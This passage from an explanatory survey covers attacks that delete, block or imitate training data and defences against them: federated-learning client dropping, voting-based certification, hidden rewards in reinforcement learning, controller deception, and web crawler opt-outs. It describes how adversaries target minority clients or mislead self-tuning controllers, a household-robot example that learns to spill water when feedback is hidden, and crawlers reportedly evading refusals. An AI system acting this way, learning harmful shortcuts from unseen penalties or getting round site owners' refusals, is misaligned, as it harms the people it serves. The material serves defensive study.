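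When Koyuncu and colleagues wrote in 2024, no defence had been designed for these attacks. They tested two general defences that score each training record by how much it helps on a clean set of data, then discard the lowest scorers. On the house-price data, one defence made income statistically significant again after discarding 30% of the records, but the model's weights remained six to seven times closer to the adversary's target than to the true values. On wine-quality data, the other defence failed even after discarding half the records. Both defences only remove more data, so they can't restore the values the adversary hid.

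Another possible defence is to model the cause of the gaps together with the data. Koyuncu and colleagues expect this to give some protection, but it requires assumptions about that cause. For example, some methods assume that, given the complete data, gaps in one variable are independent of gaps in another. An adversary can deliberately violate such an assumption.

### When no amount of data is enough

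In the examples so far, the harm is roughly proportional to the amount of data removed, but learning theorists have shown that it can be far larger. In their setting, a learner receives samples from an unknown distribution in a known family and has to estimate that distribution. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions assign to the same event. A family is learnable if enough samples can bring this error below any chosen level.

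With an adversary whose budget is η, some error is unavoidable, so theorists ask for

error ≤ αη + ε,

where α is a fixed number and ε can be as small as the learner likes, given enough samples. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, prove that every learnable family meets this standard against an oblivious additive adversary, with α = 2. The learner tries every subset large enough to leave out all the false records, fits a distribution to each, and compares the results with the data to choose the best. At least one subset contains only true records. This shows what is possible, but nobody could run it on a realistic data set. There are about 10<sup>85</sup> ways to choose which 950 of 1,000 records to trust.

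The same guarantee fails for an oblivious subtractive adversary. To prove this, Ben-David and colleagues construct a family of distributions, each containing a rare label that identifies it. In one such distribution, 90% of the records are identical, 9.9% are spread evenly over a finite set of values, and 0.1% are a label naming that set. A learner that receives 3,000 records has a 95% chance of finding the label, from which it can work out the whole distribution.

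An adversary can remove the label with a budget of only 0.1%. The learner then has to infer the set from the values it sees, and because the set can be any size, no fixed number of samples is enough for every case. By the paper's bound, the learner can't guarantee an error below about 1.2%, which is 12 times the budget. Other members of the family have rarer labels, which can make this multiple arbitrarily large, so no fixed α works.

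*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that an adaptive adversary can also defeat the learner by adding records. Suppose the true set is very large. The adversary looks at the values in the sample and adds the label of a much smaller set that contains all of them. If the true set is the small one, the adversary adds the label of the large one. Either way, the learner receives similar values and both labels, and can't tell which label is false. An oblivious adversary would have to choose the false label in advance, and the sample would soon include values outside the smaller set.

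Learnability therefore always survives an oblivious additive adversary, but may not survive an adaptive additive adversary or either kind of subtractive adversary.

These results are about the worst possible family, which Lechner and colleagues themselves call "somewhat contrived". The family needs an unlimited number of possible values. If the number is finite, the learner can count how often each value occurs. Deleting a share η of the sample changes the proportions by at most η in total variation distance, so with enough records the error is at most η + ε, even against an adaptive adversary. In the opening example, deleting 5% of the logs changed the failure rate by 4.7 points. But the number of records needed grows with the number of possible values, which is enormous for data such as camera images.

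Blanc and Valiant's proposed defence, running the original method on a random subset of a larger sample, also fits these results. The larger sample's size depends on how many ways the adversary can change each record. A subtractive adversary can only keep or delete a record, so the number of possible values doesn't matter. An additive adversary can insert any value, so the bound on the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values, which is infinite in Lechner's family. Against deletion, the defence makes an adaptive adversary no more powerful than an oblivious one, but an oblivious adversary can still remove the labels.

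Ben-David and colleagues show that a family of distributions is safe from deletion if a learner can estimate it under the strictest form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. For such a family, a finite list of candidate distributions is enough to reach any chosen accuracy, so the learner doesn't need a rare label to find the right one.

*Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (Boushehrian and Najafi, 2025) shows that more familiar families of distributions, including mixtures of bell curves, can still be learned when an adversary changes a limited number of records by a limited amount and deletes none. The number of records required grows with the square of the number changed, so the result doesn't cover an adversary who can change 5% of the data however much is collected.

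The contrived family suggests that ordinary data may be vulnerable where a few records, such as the only logs of a flight with ice on the rotors, hold information found nowhere else. The operator should copy those records first, because an adversary could delete them with very little effort.

### Finding the gaps and checking what was in them

Worst-case bounds require the operator to know how many records are missing. A drone can make missing logs countable by numbering each log and including the number in the part it signs. If logs 412 and 415 arrive but 413 and 414 don't, the operator knows that two are missing, but not what they contained or whether anyone removed them on purpose.

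Numbering has several weak points:

- **Missing logs at the end of a series** leave no gap in the numbers. The drone should regularly send a signed total by another route, and the operator should store it away from the logs.
- **A drone whose logs are all missing** leaves no numbers to check. The operator needs a separate list of its drones and their flights.
- **A counter that restarts after a power failure** can produce duplicate numbers or hide a loss, so the drone must keep its count when it has no power.
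- **A reading that the drone never recorded** has no number. If someone jams a sensor, the drone should write a signed entry saying that the reading is missing.

The drone should also sign each log as a whole. If it signs every field separately, an intermediary can remove the wind speed and pass on the rest, as in *Deception by Omission*. If it signs the whole log, removing a field makes the signature invalid. To hide the wind speed, the intermediary then has to remove the entire log, which leaves a gap in the log numbers.

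An independent audit can show whether the remaining logs are biased. The operator might pick 400 flights at random from its order book and ask the customers whether their parcels arrived. If the true failure rate is 10%, the audit will usually come within about three percentage points of it, so the 5.3% from the logs would look too low. With 100 flights, the margin is about six points, and the operator could easily miss the problem. The adversary must not be able to influence which flights the operator picks or what the customers report.

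If the operator can tell from the numbers which logs are missing, it can start with those flights. Suppose 25 of the 50 customers reply, and all 25 say the delivery failed. The operator now knows of 75 failures in 1,000 flights, with 25 outcomes still unknown, so the range for the failure rate narrows from 5–10% to 7.5–10%.

An audit also has to check the conclusion that matters. The adversary in *Deception by Omission* chooses a false model that fits the data well overall, so the model may pass a general test of fit. Comparing the late rates of flights in strong wind and other flights would reveal more. If 400 flights were audited, half of them in strong wind, and the two late rates were 60% and 40%, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about five points.

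### Limiting the effect of each record

The operator can also train its model so that a few missing records can't change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote.

A fixed formula called a hash function assigns each record to a part based on the record's contents, so deleting or adding one record changes only one part and can affect at most one vote. This wouldn't hold if the operator put the first 20 records in one part and the next 20 in another, because deleting the first record would shift all the others. Training on the same data must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random numbers used in training.

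Suppose 50 models vote on whether a landing spot is clear, blocked or uncertain. "Blocked" gets 35 votes, "clear" gets 12 and "uncertain" gets three. At worst, each inserted or deleted record moves one vote from "blocked" to "clear", which reduces the lead by two. After 11 such changes the result is 24 to 23, and "blocked" still wins. After 12 it is 23 to 24. The number of changes that the prediction is certain to withstand is

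⌊(n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> − t)/2⌋,

where n<sub>1</sub> is the number of votes for the winner, n<sub>2</sub> the number for its closest rival, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Here the answer is 11 in either case. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The same vote therefore withstands any five altered records.

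The guarantee covers deletion and insertion equally and holds however the adversary chooses the records. It ensures only that the prediction matches the one the original data would have produced, which may be wrong.

The table shows how many inserted or deleted images the method could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Training data | Changes withstood |
|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | More than 500 |
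| CIFAR-10: small photographs of animals and vehicles | 9 |
| German traffic signs | 20 |

Nine images is less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and 500 is only about 0.8% of MNIST's 60,000. For the rest of the test images, the method gives a weaker guarantee or none.

Accuracy falls because each model gets so little data. A vote can withstand at most half as many changes as there are models, so withstanding 500 changes on MNIST takes at least 1,000 models, with an average of no more than 60 images each. Models trained on so few examples make more mistakes, and voting doesn't correct all of them.

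Levine and Feizi reduce this loss of accuracy when the adversary can change only the labels. Each model then learns from all the images but only its own share of the labels. On MNIST, this version was more than 93% accurate, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks, and its predictions on at least half of the test images could withstand more than 600 changed labels. It doesn't protect against deleted images, because deleting an image affects every model.

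Running the system also takes more computation, because every model has to run for each prediction. A small drone might be able to run five models but not a thousand. Training takes less computation than the number of models suggests, because each record is used to train only one of them.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes another way to divide the data, called bagging, in which each model learns from a random sample of the records. One record may then affect several models, and the guarantee is probabilistic.

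There may be little room to improve on voting itself. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs at least n clean records, a training set of N records can withstand at most N/n harmful changes, up to a constant factor. Splitting the data into N/n parts and voting comes close to that limit. If the conjecture is right, the best way to withstand more changes is to use a learner that needs fewer records. For instance, the operator could start from a model that already recognises common objects, provided the adversary had no access to that model's training data.

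Voting can't protect the operator in the opening example, where the adversary deleted 50 of 1,000 logs. To withstand 50 deletions, the operator would need at least 100 models, each trained on about ten logs, and even then all the models would have to agree. With an average of one failure in every ten logs, many of the models would have no failures to learn from. For a loss of that size, the operator needs to find the gap and recover some of the missing records.

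## Protecting systems that learn from a live stream

An operator that retrains its software on stored flight logs can check them for gaps before training. A system that keeps learning during use has less time to check, because each batch of data changes the model before the next one arrives. If the data stops, the model goes out of date. A landing model last updated in summer may misjudge snow-covered gardens, even though nobody has tampered with it.

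The system's own decisions also affect what it can learn next. Suppose someone blocks all reports of successful deliveries to one street for a week, and a delivery drone's software starts avoiding that street. The drone then gets no evidence that the street is safe, so a week of denial can affect the system for months.

### Dropping devices from federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to randomly selected devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, called an update. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. Someone who controls part of the network can block a client's updates without breaking into the client or the server.

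In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) show that a network-level adversary can ruin a model's performance on one kind of data while barely affecting its performance on the rest. They suggest that a government might do this to a word-prediction model that serves speakers of a minority language.

The adversary first has to work out which clients hold the relevant data. Encryption hides the contents of an update but not who sent it. The adversary can also join as an ordinary client, which gives it the shared model in every round. It tests each new model on its own examples of the target class and credits any improvement to everyone who took part. The score of client j is the average of

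ℓ(f<sub>t−1</sub>, D\*) − ℓ(f<sub>t</sub>, D\*)

over the rounds t that j joined, where ℓ is the model's error, f<sub>t</sub> is the model after round t and D\* is the adversary's set of examples.

Suppose the error falls by 0.3 when clients A and B take part, by 0.3 with A and C, and not at all with B and C. A's average is 0.3, while B and C each average 0.15, so A probably holds the useful data. This takes longer with more clients. In a text-sorting task where 15 clients held the target class, the method found about 12 of them after 70 rounds of encrypted traffic. In a handwritten-digit task, it found seven of 15.

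The text task sorts articles into 14 categories. Severi and colleagues dropped five of the 15 relevant clients, then added five clients that sent poisoned updates. The table shows accuracy on one target category.

| Who can see individual updates | No attack | Five clients dropped | Dropped, with defence | Dropped and poisoned | Dropped and poisoned, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary and server | 87% | 17% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
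| Server only (encrypted traffic) | 87% | 22% | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Neither | 87% | 32% | 96% | 0% | 93% |

The most quoted result, the fall in accuracy from 87% to 17%, assumes unencrypted traffic, which Severi and colleagues don't expect in practice. With encryption, accuracy still falls to 22%, but accuracy over all 14 categories falls only from 96% to 92%, so an operator watching the overall figure might not notice.

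Which clients the adversary drops matters far more than how many. In a shorter run of the text task, dropping five chosen clients under encryption cut accuracy on the target category from 53% to 6%, while dropping five at random left it at 54%. In a test with pictures of clothing, an adversary that could observe only 20 of 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

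A denier who targets overall accuracy seems to do less damage. *DROPFL*, a 2024 conference poster by Qian, Shen and colleagues, describes an attack that estimates how much each compromised client's data is worth and drops the most valuable first. In one image test with data spread unevenly across clients, this cut accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. It also slowed training. The two studies used different tasks and budgets, but the difference in their results makes sense because many clients can supply common data and only a few can supply rare data.

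### Sampling useful clients more often

Severi and colleagues' defence uses the same method as the adversary. The server scores the clients on its own examples of the threatened class, then doubles the most useful clients' chances of being selected. If there are 60 clients and the server picks out ten, each of those ten becomes 2.5 times as likely to take part as each of the others, because doubling their chances lowers the others'.

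The defence improved on the original 87% because the target class was under-represented even before the attack. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting this existing shortage, and an operator could get that part without being attacked.

When attackers combined dropping with poisoning, accuracy on the target category was 3–5% if the server only sampled useful clients more often, and 0% if it only clipped the updates. Clipping shrinks any update above a fixed size down to that size. The server needed both defenses because clipping limits the poison but doesn't replace the missing data.

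The defence can fail in several ways:

- **The adversary drops every client with the target class.** Accuracy was zero when this happened from the start of training. The server then has to recruit new clients with the same kind of data.
- **The server has no examples of its own.** It can't score clients on a minority language if it has no text in that language, or doesn't know that the language is under threat.
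- **Too many groups need help.** Doubling one client's chances lowers someone else's, so the server can't do it for more than half of the clients.
- **Few clients hold the data, and the adversary can read the updates.** In a digit task with nine relevant clients, dropping six cut accuracy from 66% to 18%, and the defence restored only 44%.
- **A malicious client earns a high score first.** It could send useful updates until the server selects it more often, then start sending poison. The published tests don't cover this.

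Scoring also reveals something about each client's data, which may undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Some systems use cryptography so that the server sees only the combined update. With this restriction, the defence worked almost as well on the text task but less well on the digits. With 15 relevant clients and both attacks, accuracy on the digit 1 recovered to 84%, compared with 94% when the server could see individual updates.

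### How robust averaging can exclude honest minorities

Many defences against poisoning discard updates that differ from the rest or give them less weight, which can exclude honest clients whose data is unusual. Suppose ten drones each propose a correction to a shared wind setting. Eight fly inland and propose no change. The other two are either honest drones on a windy coast that propose +1, or an attacker's drones that propose +10.

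| How the server combines the updates | Two honest coastal drones | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Average without the two highest and two lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Average after clipping at 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The median and the trimmed average stop the attackers completely, but the model also learns nothing about the coast. Blocking both coastal drones would have had the same result. Clipping lets through half of the honest correction and the same amount of poison. No rule based only on the size and direction of updates can distinguish an honest minority from attackers who imitate one.

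An adversary can also make the problem worse by dropping some of the minority clients. Suppose a system has 60 clients, 15 of which hold the target class, and ten take part in each round. If updates from the target-class clients all push the model in the same direction, and the server discards the two most extreme updates on each side, the target-class updates affect the model only when at least three arrive. That happens in about 48% of rounds, and in about 21% after the adversary drops five of the 15 clients.

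Discarding outliers doesn't reliably keep attackers out either. Severi and colleagues note that earlier researchers got targeted poisoning attacks past several rules of this kind, including Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours. Such a rule may accept an attacker's update that stays near the majority and reject an honest update from a coastal drone.

The operator should therefore record whose updates the rule discards and test the model separately on each group it has to serve. Comparing coastal drones with each other would also help, if the server knows which drones fly there and an attacker can't easily join the group. Clipping is the safer default when clients' data differ a lot. Trimming suits clients that should send similar updates, such as identical machines in one factory.

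### Labels that arrive late or never

A model that predicts failed deliveries uses customers' reports as its labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deliveries fail, and half of the affected customers report the failure on the first day and the rest by the end of the third. If the software retrains after one day and counts every delivery without a report as successful, it learns a failure rate of 5% instead of 10%.

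The system could wait three days, but then its newest labels are always three days old. Whether that matters depends on how fast the failure rate changes. If the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, waiting puts the estimate off by 0.3 points, far less than the five-point error from counting silence as success. If heavy snow doubles the rate overnight, waiting leaves the estimate ten points too low for three days.

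The software could also correct for the usual delay. Half of all failure reports normally arrive on the first day, so 50 reports imply about 100 failures. This correction fails if an adversary changes the delay. If the adversary holds back half of the first day's reports, the software receives 25, doubles them to 50, and estimates 5% again.

Missing labels do the most harm when the right answer changes but the inputs don't. If customers start objecting to parcels left by the gate, the camera images look the same as before, and only the labels reveal the change. Snow, by contrast, shows up in the images, so the software can detect it even if no customer replies.

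Auditing randomly chosen customers helps here, as it does with stored logs. If the operator phones 20 of them a day, after a week it would probably notice if the failure rate had risen from 10% to 20%, but not if it had risen only to 12%.

### Rewards that the agent can't see

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most methods assume that the agent sees a reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, even though the spill is still a mistake.

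A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task: the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. At each step the environment produces a reward r<sup>E</sup>, and the agent sees either a number or ⊥, which means "unobservable". The monitor can have its own costs and rewards, r<sup>M</sup>, such as the price of asking a person for feedback. The agent should maximise the expected total of

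r<sup>E</sup> + r<sup>M</sup>,

with later rewards discounted, including every r<sup>E</sup> that it never sees.

Recording an unseen reward as zero can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose the robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for spilling water. It can always measure how much battery charge it has used, but an adversary blocks 90% of the owner's feedback.

| Choice | True value | Average value recorded when unseen rewards count as zero |
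|---|---|---|
| Wait at the charging dock | 0 | 0 |
| Water a dry plant, using 0.2 of battery | +0.8 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Take a shortcut that spills water, saving 0.2 of battery | −0.8 | −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1 |

The robot learns to take the shortcut and let the plants die. Battery use counts in full while the owner's feedback counts for a tenth, so even random blocking distorts the comparison between watering and the shortcut. Watering scores higher only if the robot receives more than 20% of the feedback.

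Ignoring steps with no visible reward works in this example if the adversary blocks rewards at random, although the robot learns from only a tenth of its experience. It can fail if the adversary hides every scolding, because the robot discards every step in which it spilled water, and its estimate of the shortcut's value never changes. If that estimate started high, the robot keeps taking the shortcut.

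Parisi and colleagues propose that the agent estimate each reward from the occasions when it was visible, and use the estimate whenever the reward is hidden. They prove that this leads to the best behaviour if the agent can try everything repeatedly, has some chance of seeing every reward, and never sees a false one. An adversary who always hides the scoldings leaves the agent no chance of seeing them. No algorithm can learn whether spills are harmful if it would see the same evidence either way.

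The agent might still guess missing rewards from similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict rewards for a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot learned near-optimal behaviour in some cases where certain rewards were never visible. Replacing missing rewards with zero, or ignoring the steps where they were missing, could lead to worse behaviour even with a neural network.

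The robot can also guess wrong, for example by watering a cactus when it has only had feedback on ferns. Mohammedalamen and Bowling therefore train several reward models and improve the robot's behaviour against the k most pessimistic of N sampled models. If three models predict +1, +0.5 and −1 for watering the cactus, the average is slightly positive, so a robot that used the average would water it. With k = 1, the robot plans for the −1 prediction and leaves the cactus alone. This only helps if at least one model predicts harm.

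### Going to look for missing feedback

An agent can sometimes act to restore its feedback, by moving to a room with a working sensor or waiting until the owner is home. Many learning algorithms won't do this if it means giving up some reward. They explore through optimism, assigning a high value to anything untried and lowering it when the reward is lower than expected.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how optimistic exploration can fail in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. It can't see the reward, so it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the small coin. The best long-run behaviour is to collect the large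 coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at some point to learn which coin is worth more.

Their algorithm instead keeps count of how often it has tried each action in each state. At step t it finds the least-tried combination, with count N, and goes there if

log t / N

exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it does what currently looks best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent explores after 10,000 steps if any combination has fewer than about nine tries, and after a million steps if any has fewer than about 14. It therefore never stops exploring altogether, but spends a shrinking share of its time on it.

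An agent may not see the reward for an action it tries, particularly if someone is blocking it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that ensures it finds the observable rewards and gives a worst-case guarantee when others can never be seen. The paper also provides the first performance bound for this setting that applies after a finite amount of experience.

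Planning for the worst is sensible when a mistake could injure someone, but an adversary who blocks all feedback from a street could make a cautious drone avoid it. Exploration can also cause physical damage. A drone shouldn't test whether a roof will hold it just because it has little data on that roof, so the operator needs to restrict exploration to actions that are safe whatever the reward.

### Data that imitation makes useless

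An adversary can spoil a defender's existing data without access to it. Suppose an operator filters out fake delivery reports by checking whether the customer's account is over a month old and whether the report includes a photograph. Genuine reports pass both checks and the known fakes pass neither. The filter accepts any report that passes at least one.

An attacker who adds only a photograph to fake reports gets through, but the operator can respond by requiring an old account. If the fake reports have both a photograph and an old account, no filter using those features can distinguish them from genuine ones. This is called data nullification. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) use a similar example in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* and point out that the defender then has to find new features and collect new training data.

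They argue that a stricter filter can make recovery harder. With ten yes-or-no features, a filter that requires all ten accepts one random guess in 1,024, but every fake it accepts is a perfect imitation. A filter that checks only one feature accepts half of all guesses, and only one in 512 of those is perfect. Each guess is therefore equally likely to be a perfect imitation under either filter, but when the strict filter accepts one, the attacker learns that it is perfect.

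Sethi and colleagues tested this with an attacker who probed filters and learned from what the filters accepted. They ran the test on an artificial data set and on one containing mouse movements used to tell people from bots.

| Data | Filter | Attacks that got through | Attacks that closely resembled genuine data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | Strict | 4% | 67% |
| Artificial, 10 features | Looser | 99% | 10% |
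| Mouse movements | Strict | 88% | 23% |
| Mouse movements | Looser | 99% | 1% |

On the artificial data, many operators would reasonably prefer the strict filter, because stopping 96% of attacks may be worth a harder recovery. On the mouse data, the strict filter stops far fewer attacks, so the case for the looser filter is stronger.

Sethi and colleagues also suggest leaving some useful features out of the deployed model, so that probing can't reveal their importance. The defender keeps them for detecting attacks and retraining. On a set of phishing websites, holding back half of the features lowered the model's accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%. About 99% of attacks got through either way, but more of them made models trained on different features clearly disagree, which made those attacks easier to spot. The share that did so rose from 19% to 56%, but on the mouse data it rose only from 0.2%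 to 7.5%. Holding features back also gives no protection against an attacker who has real examples to copy.

### Misleading a controller that tunes itself

Some controllers learn their settings from recordings of the machine they control. An adversary who can push the machine during the recording can make the controller learn the wrong settings. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies the reverse case, in which a defender misleads an attacker who is learning how to disrupt a system. It shows that the same mathematics applies when an attacker misleads a controller, and that this version is easier to solve.

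Take a drone whose distance x from its intended position changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u,

where u is the controller's correction. If a is positive, errors grow unless the controller acts. Suppose the controller uses u = −zx and wants to minimise the total of x² + u² over time. The best setting is

z = a + √(a² + 1).

If a = 1, the controller should learn z = 2.41, which makes errors shrink at a rate of 1.41 per second. If an attacker applies an extra push of −3x while the controller gathers data, the drone behaves as though a = −2, so the controller learns z = 0.24 instead. When the attacker stops, errors grow at a rate of 0.76 per second and double about every 0.9 seconds.

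The attacker has only made the drone easier to control during training than it will be afterwards. The recordings of the drone's movement are accurate, so a search for false readings would find nothing. The result is the same for any learning algorithm that finds the best controller setting for the data.

The attack is hard to carry out because the adversary has to know how the machine responds, measure its full state and apply forces to it throughout the learning period. In the example, the push is also larger than the correction the controller would normally need. Fotiadis and colleagues studied linear systems and tested the defender's version on a simulated aircraft, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a real drone in wind.

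An engineer can guard against the worst outcomes by checking each new setting against basic physics. If the drone's weight and motors imply that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, only settings above 1.5 are stable across the whole range, so the check would reject z = 0.24. An attacker could still push the controller towards a setting of 1.6, which is stable but sluggish.

### Freezing the model and other choices

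An operator who suspects that something is wrong with the stream can respond in several ways.

| Response | When it is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | The training data is suspect and the world changes slowly | The model goes out of date |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The operator knows roughly when the damage began | Honest learning since then is lost unless the operator can repeat it |
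| Learn more slowly | Bad data comes in short bursts | The model adapts to real changes just as slowly |
| Mix in trusted data | Known groups or conditions might disappear from the stream | The reserve covers only what someone thought to store |
| Seek the missing feedback | Another route exists and using it is safe | It costs time or money, and the adversary may block that route too |

**Freezing** is usually the right first step when the operator has evidence of poisoning, because it stops further damage while someone investigates. How long it remains the better choice depends on how fast the model goes out of date. If a frozen model loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy a day and the attack would lower accuracy by five points, the frozen model is better for up to 50 days. If the season changes suddenly, it might be worse within a week. Freezing doesn't protect the inputs the model needs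 to act.

**Rolling back** removes damage that has already happened. Suppose the operator saves a copy of the model every seven days and discovers on day 40 that an attack began on day 25. The operator can restore the copy from day 21 and retrain it on all the data since then, except data from the suspect channel. This requires old copies, stored where the adversary can't reach them, and a record of which data went into each. Retraining is harder in federated learning because the clients calculated their later updates for a model that no longer exists, so they have to train again.

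**Slower learning** limits how far a short attack can move the model. Suppose a setting moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. With a fraction of 10%, ten false values in a row move it 65% of the way to the attacker's target. With 1%, they move it about 10%. But ten true values after a real change also move it only about 10%, and an attacker who sends 100 false values can still move it 63% of the way. Slower learning suits a quantity that changes gradually, such as battery wear, and is a poor choice for wind, which can change quickly.

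**A trusted reserve** of stored examples is the best protection against losing something the model has already learned. Severi and colleagues suspect that their shared models partly forgot the target class in rounds when no client with data from that class took part. Including a few stored examples of the class in every round of training makes the model less likely to forget it. The operator should keep some of the reserve out of training to test each new version, and add fresh examples as conditions change.

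**Seeking feedback** is the only one of these responses that can reveal how the world has changed while the stream was blocked. It should take priority when the model is going out of date quickly and correct answers are easy to get, for example by phoning customers. When trying an action is dangerous, freezing the model and relying on a person's judgement is safer.

These responses work best together. An operator that finds a poisoned channel might freeze the model, restore a clean copy, and phone customers for fresh labels until it has enough to start learning again. It should also set a date for reviewing the freeze, because an adversary who can trigger false alarms could otherwise keep the model out of date indefinitely.

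## Data withheld from language and image models

Developers train language and image models on web pages and pictures that mostly belong to other people. Often the owners themselves withhold this data, and they may have good reasons. A newspaper may not want its articles in a competing product, and a photographer may not want software to imitate her style.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that researchers first studied as attacks and that owners can use to protect their images. For example, a photographer can alter her own pictures so that a model learns nothing from them. An intruder can sabotage drones by making the same changes to their operator's landing photographs. The operator can try to undo the intruder's changes, but a developer who undoes the photographer's changes is overriding her refusal to let models learn from her pictures.

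### What each side stands to lose

Website owners have long let search engines copy their pages because search engines send them visitors. AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler (a program that collects web pages) fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the differences are very large.

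Developers answer that a model trained on fewer good sources will serve its users worse. Withholding data also harms people who don't compete with its owners. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) warn in *Consent in Crisis* that restrictions affect academic research and non-commercial AI as well as large companies.

Withholding data can hurt its owner too. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers. In the six weeks after a publisher blocked them, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that hadn't. The estimate from a panel of human readers was similar but less precise, so the fall probably isn't just a drop in bot traffic. The analysis covers only the period before May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results, so the effect of blocking may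 have changed since.

### Opt-outs, blocking and payment

Most site owners who refuse crawlers do so in robots.txt, a file that asks particular crawlers to stay away from particular pages but cannot block them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, obeyed the file. Other crawlers may not. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one of those studies also found that crawlers obey stricter instructions less often. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its crawler. Perplexity disputed this.

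A network provider can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) has by default blocked training crawlers, and AI agents acting for a user, from pages with advertisements on domains new to its service, though owners can change the setting. This blocking doesn't depend on voluntary compliance, but a crawler that successfully disguises itself may still get in.

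Site owners can also charge crawlers for access, instead of blocking them or admitting them free, through Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl service. Large publishers can negotiate their own deals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other companies. An article may therefore be in one developer's training data but missing from another's.

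None of these measures removes copies that already exist. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a large public collection of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl. It found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler, and attributes this to many owners refusing after the archive had saved their pages.

### How much of the web is restricted

Published figures range from under 1% to 60%, mainly because researchers count different things.

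| Source | Date | What it counts | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | All text in three training sets | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text from the largest sources in those sets | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | The million most visited sites | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | The thousand most visited sites | 25.2% |
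| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites | 0.7–3.8%, depending on the country |

Restrictions grew fastest in the year to April 2024. Longpre and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of the text in the three sets was restricted in mid-2023. They count text as restricted if its site shuts out at least one of several AI companies and web archives, so the others were still allowed to crawl much of the restricted text. They also found that 45% of one set, C4, came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

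Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, gives the newest figures and examines who chose to opt out. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from default settings, nearly all of them on the online-shop platform Shoptet, which refuses AI training on its shops' behalf by default. Across the vendors he studied, opt-outs that are on by default appeared on 60–95% of a vendor's sites, while those that owners must switch on appeared on 2.1% at most. The presence or absence of an opt-out is therefore weak evidence that the site's owner considered the question.

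Lawenda also found that lists of sites taken from Common Crawl underestimate the share of sites that opt out, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear on them. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those on the Common Crawl list. Anyone who estimates withholding from the data that was collected will have the same problem.

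### What the remaining pages lack

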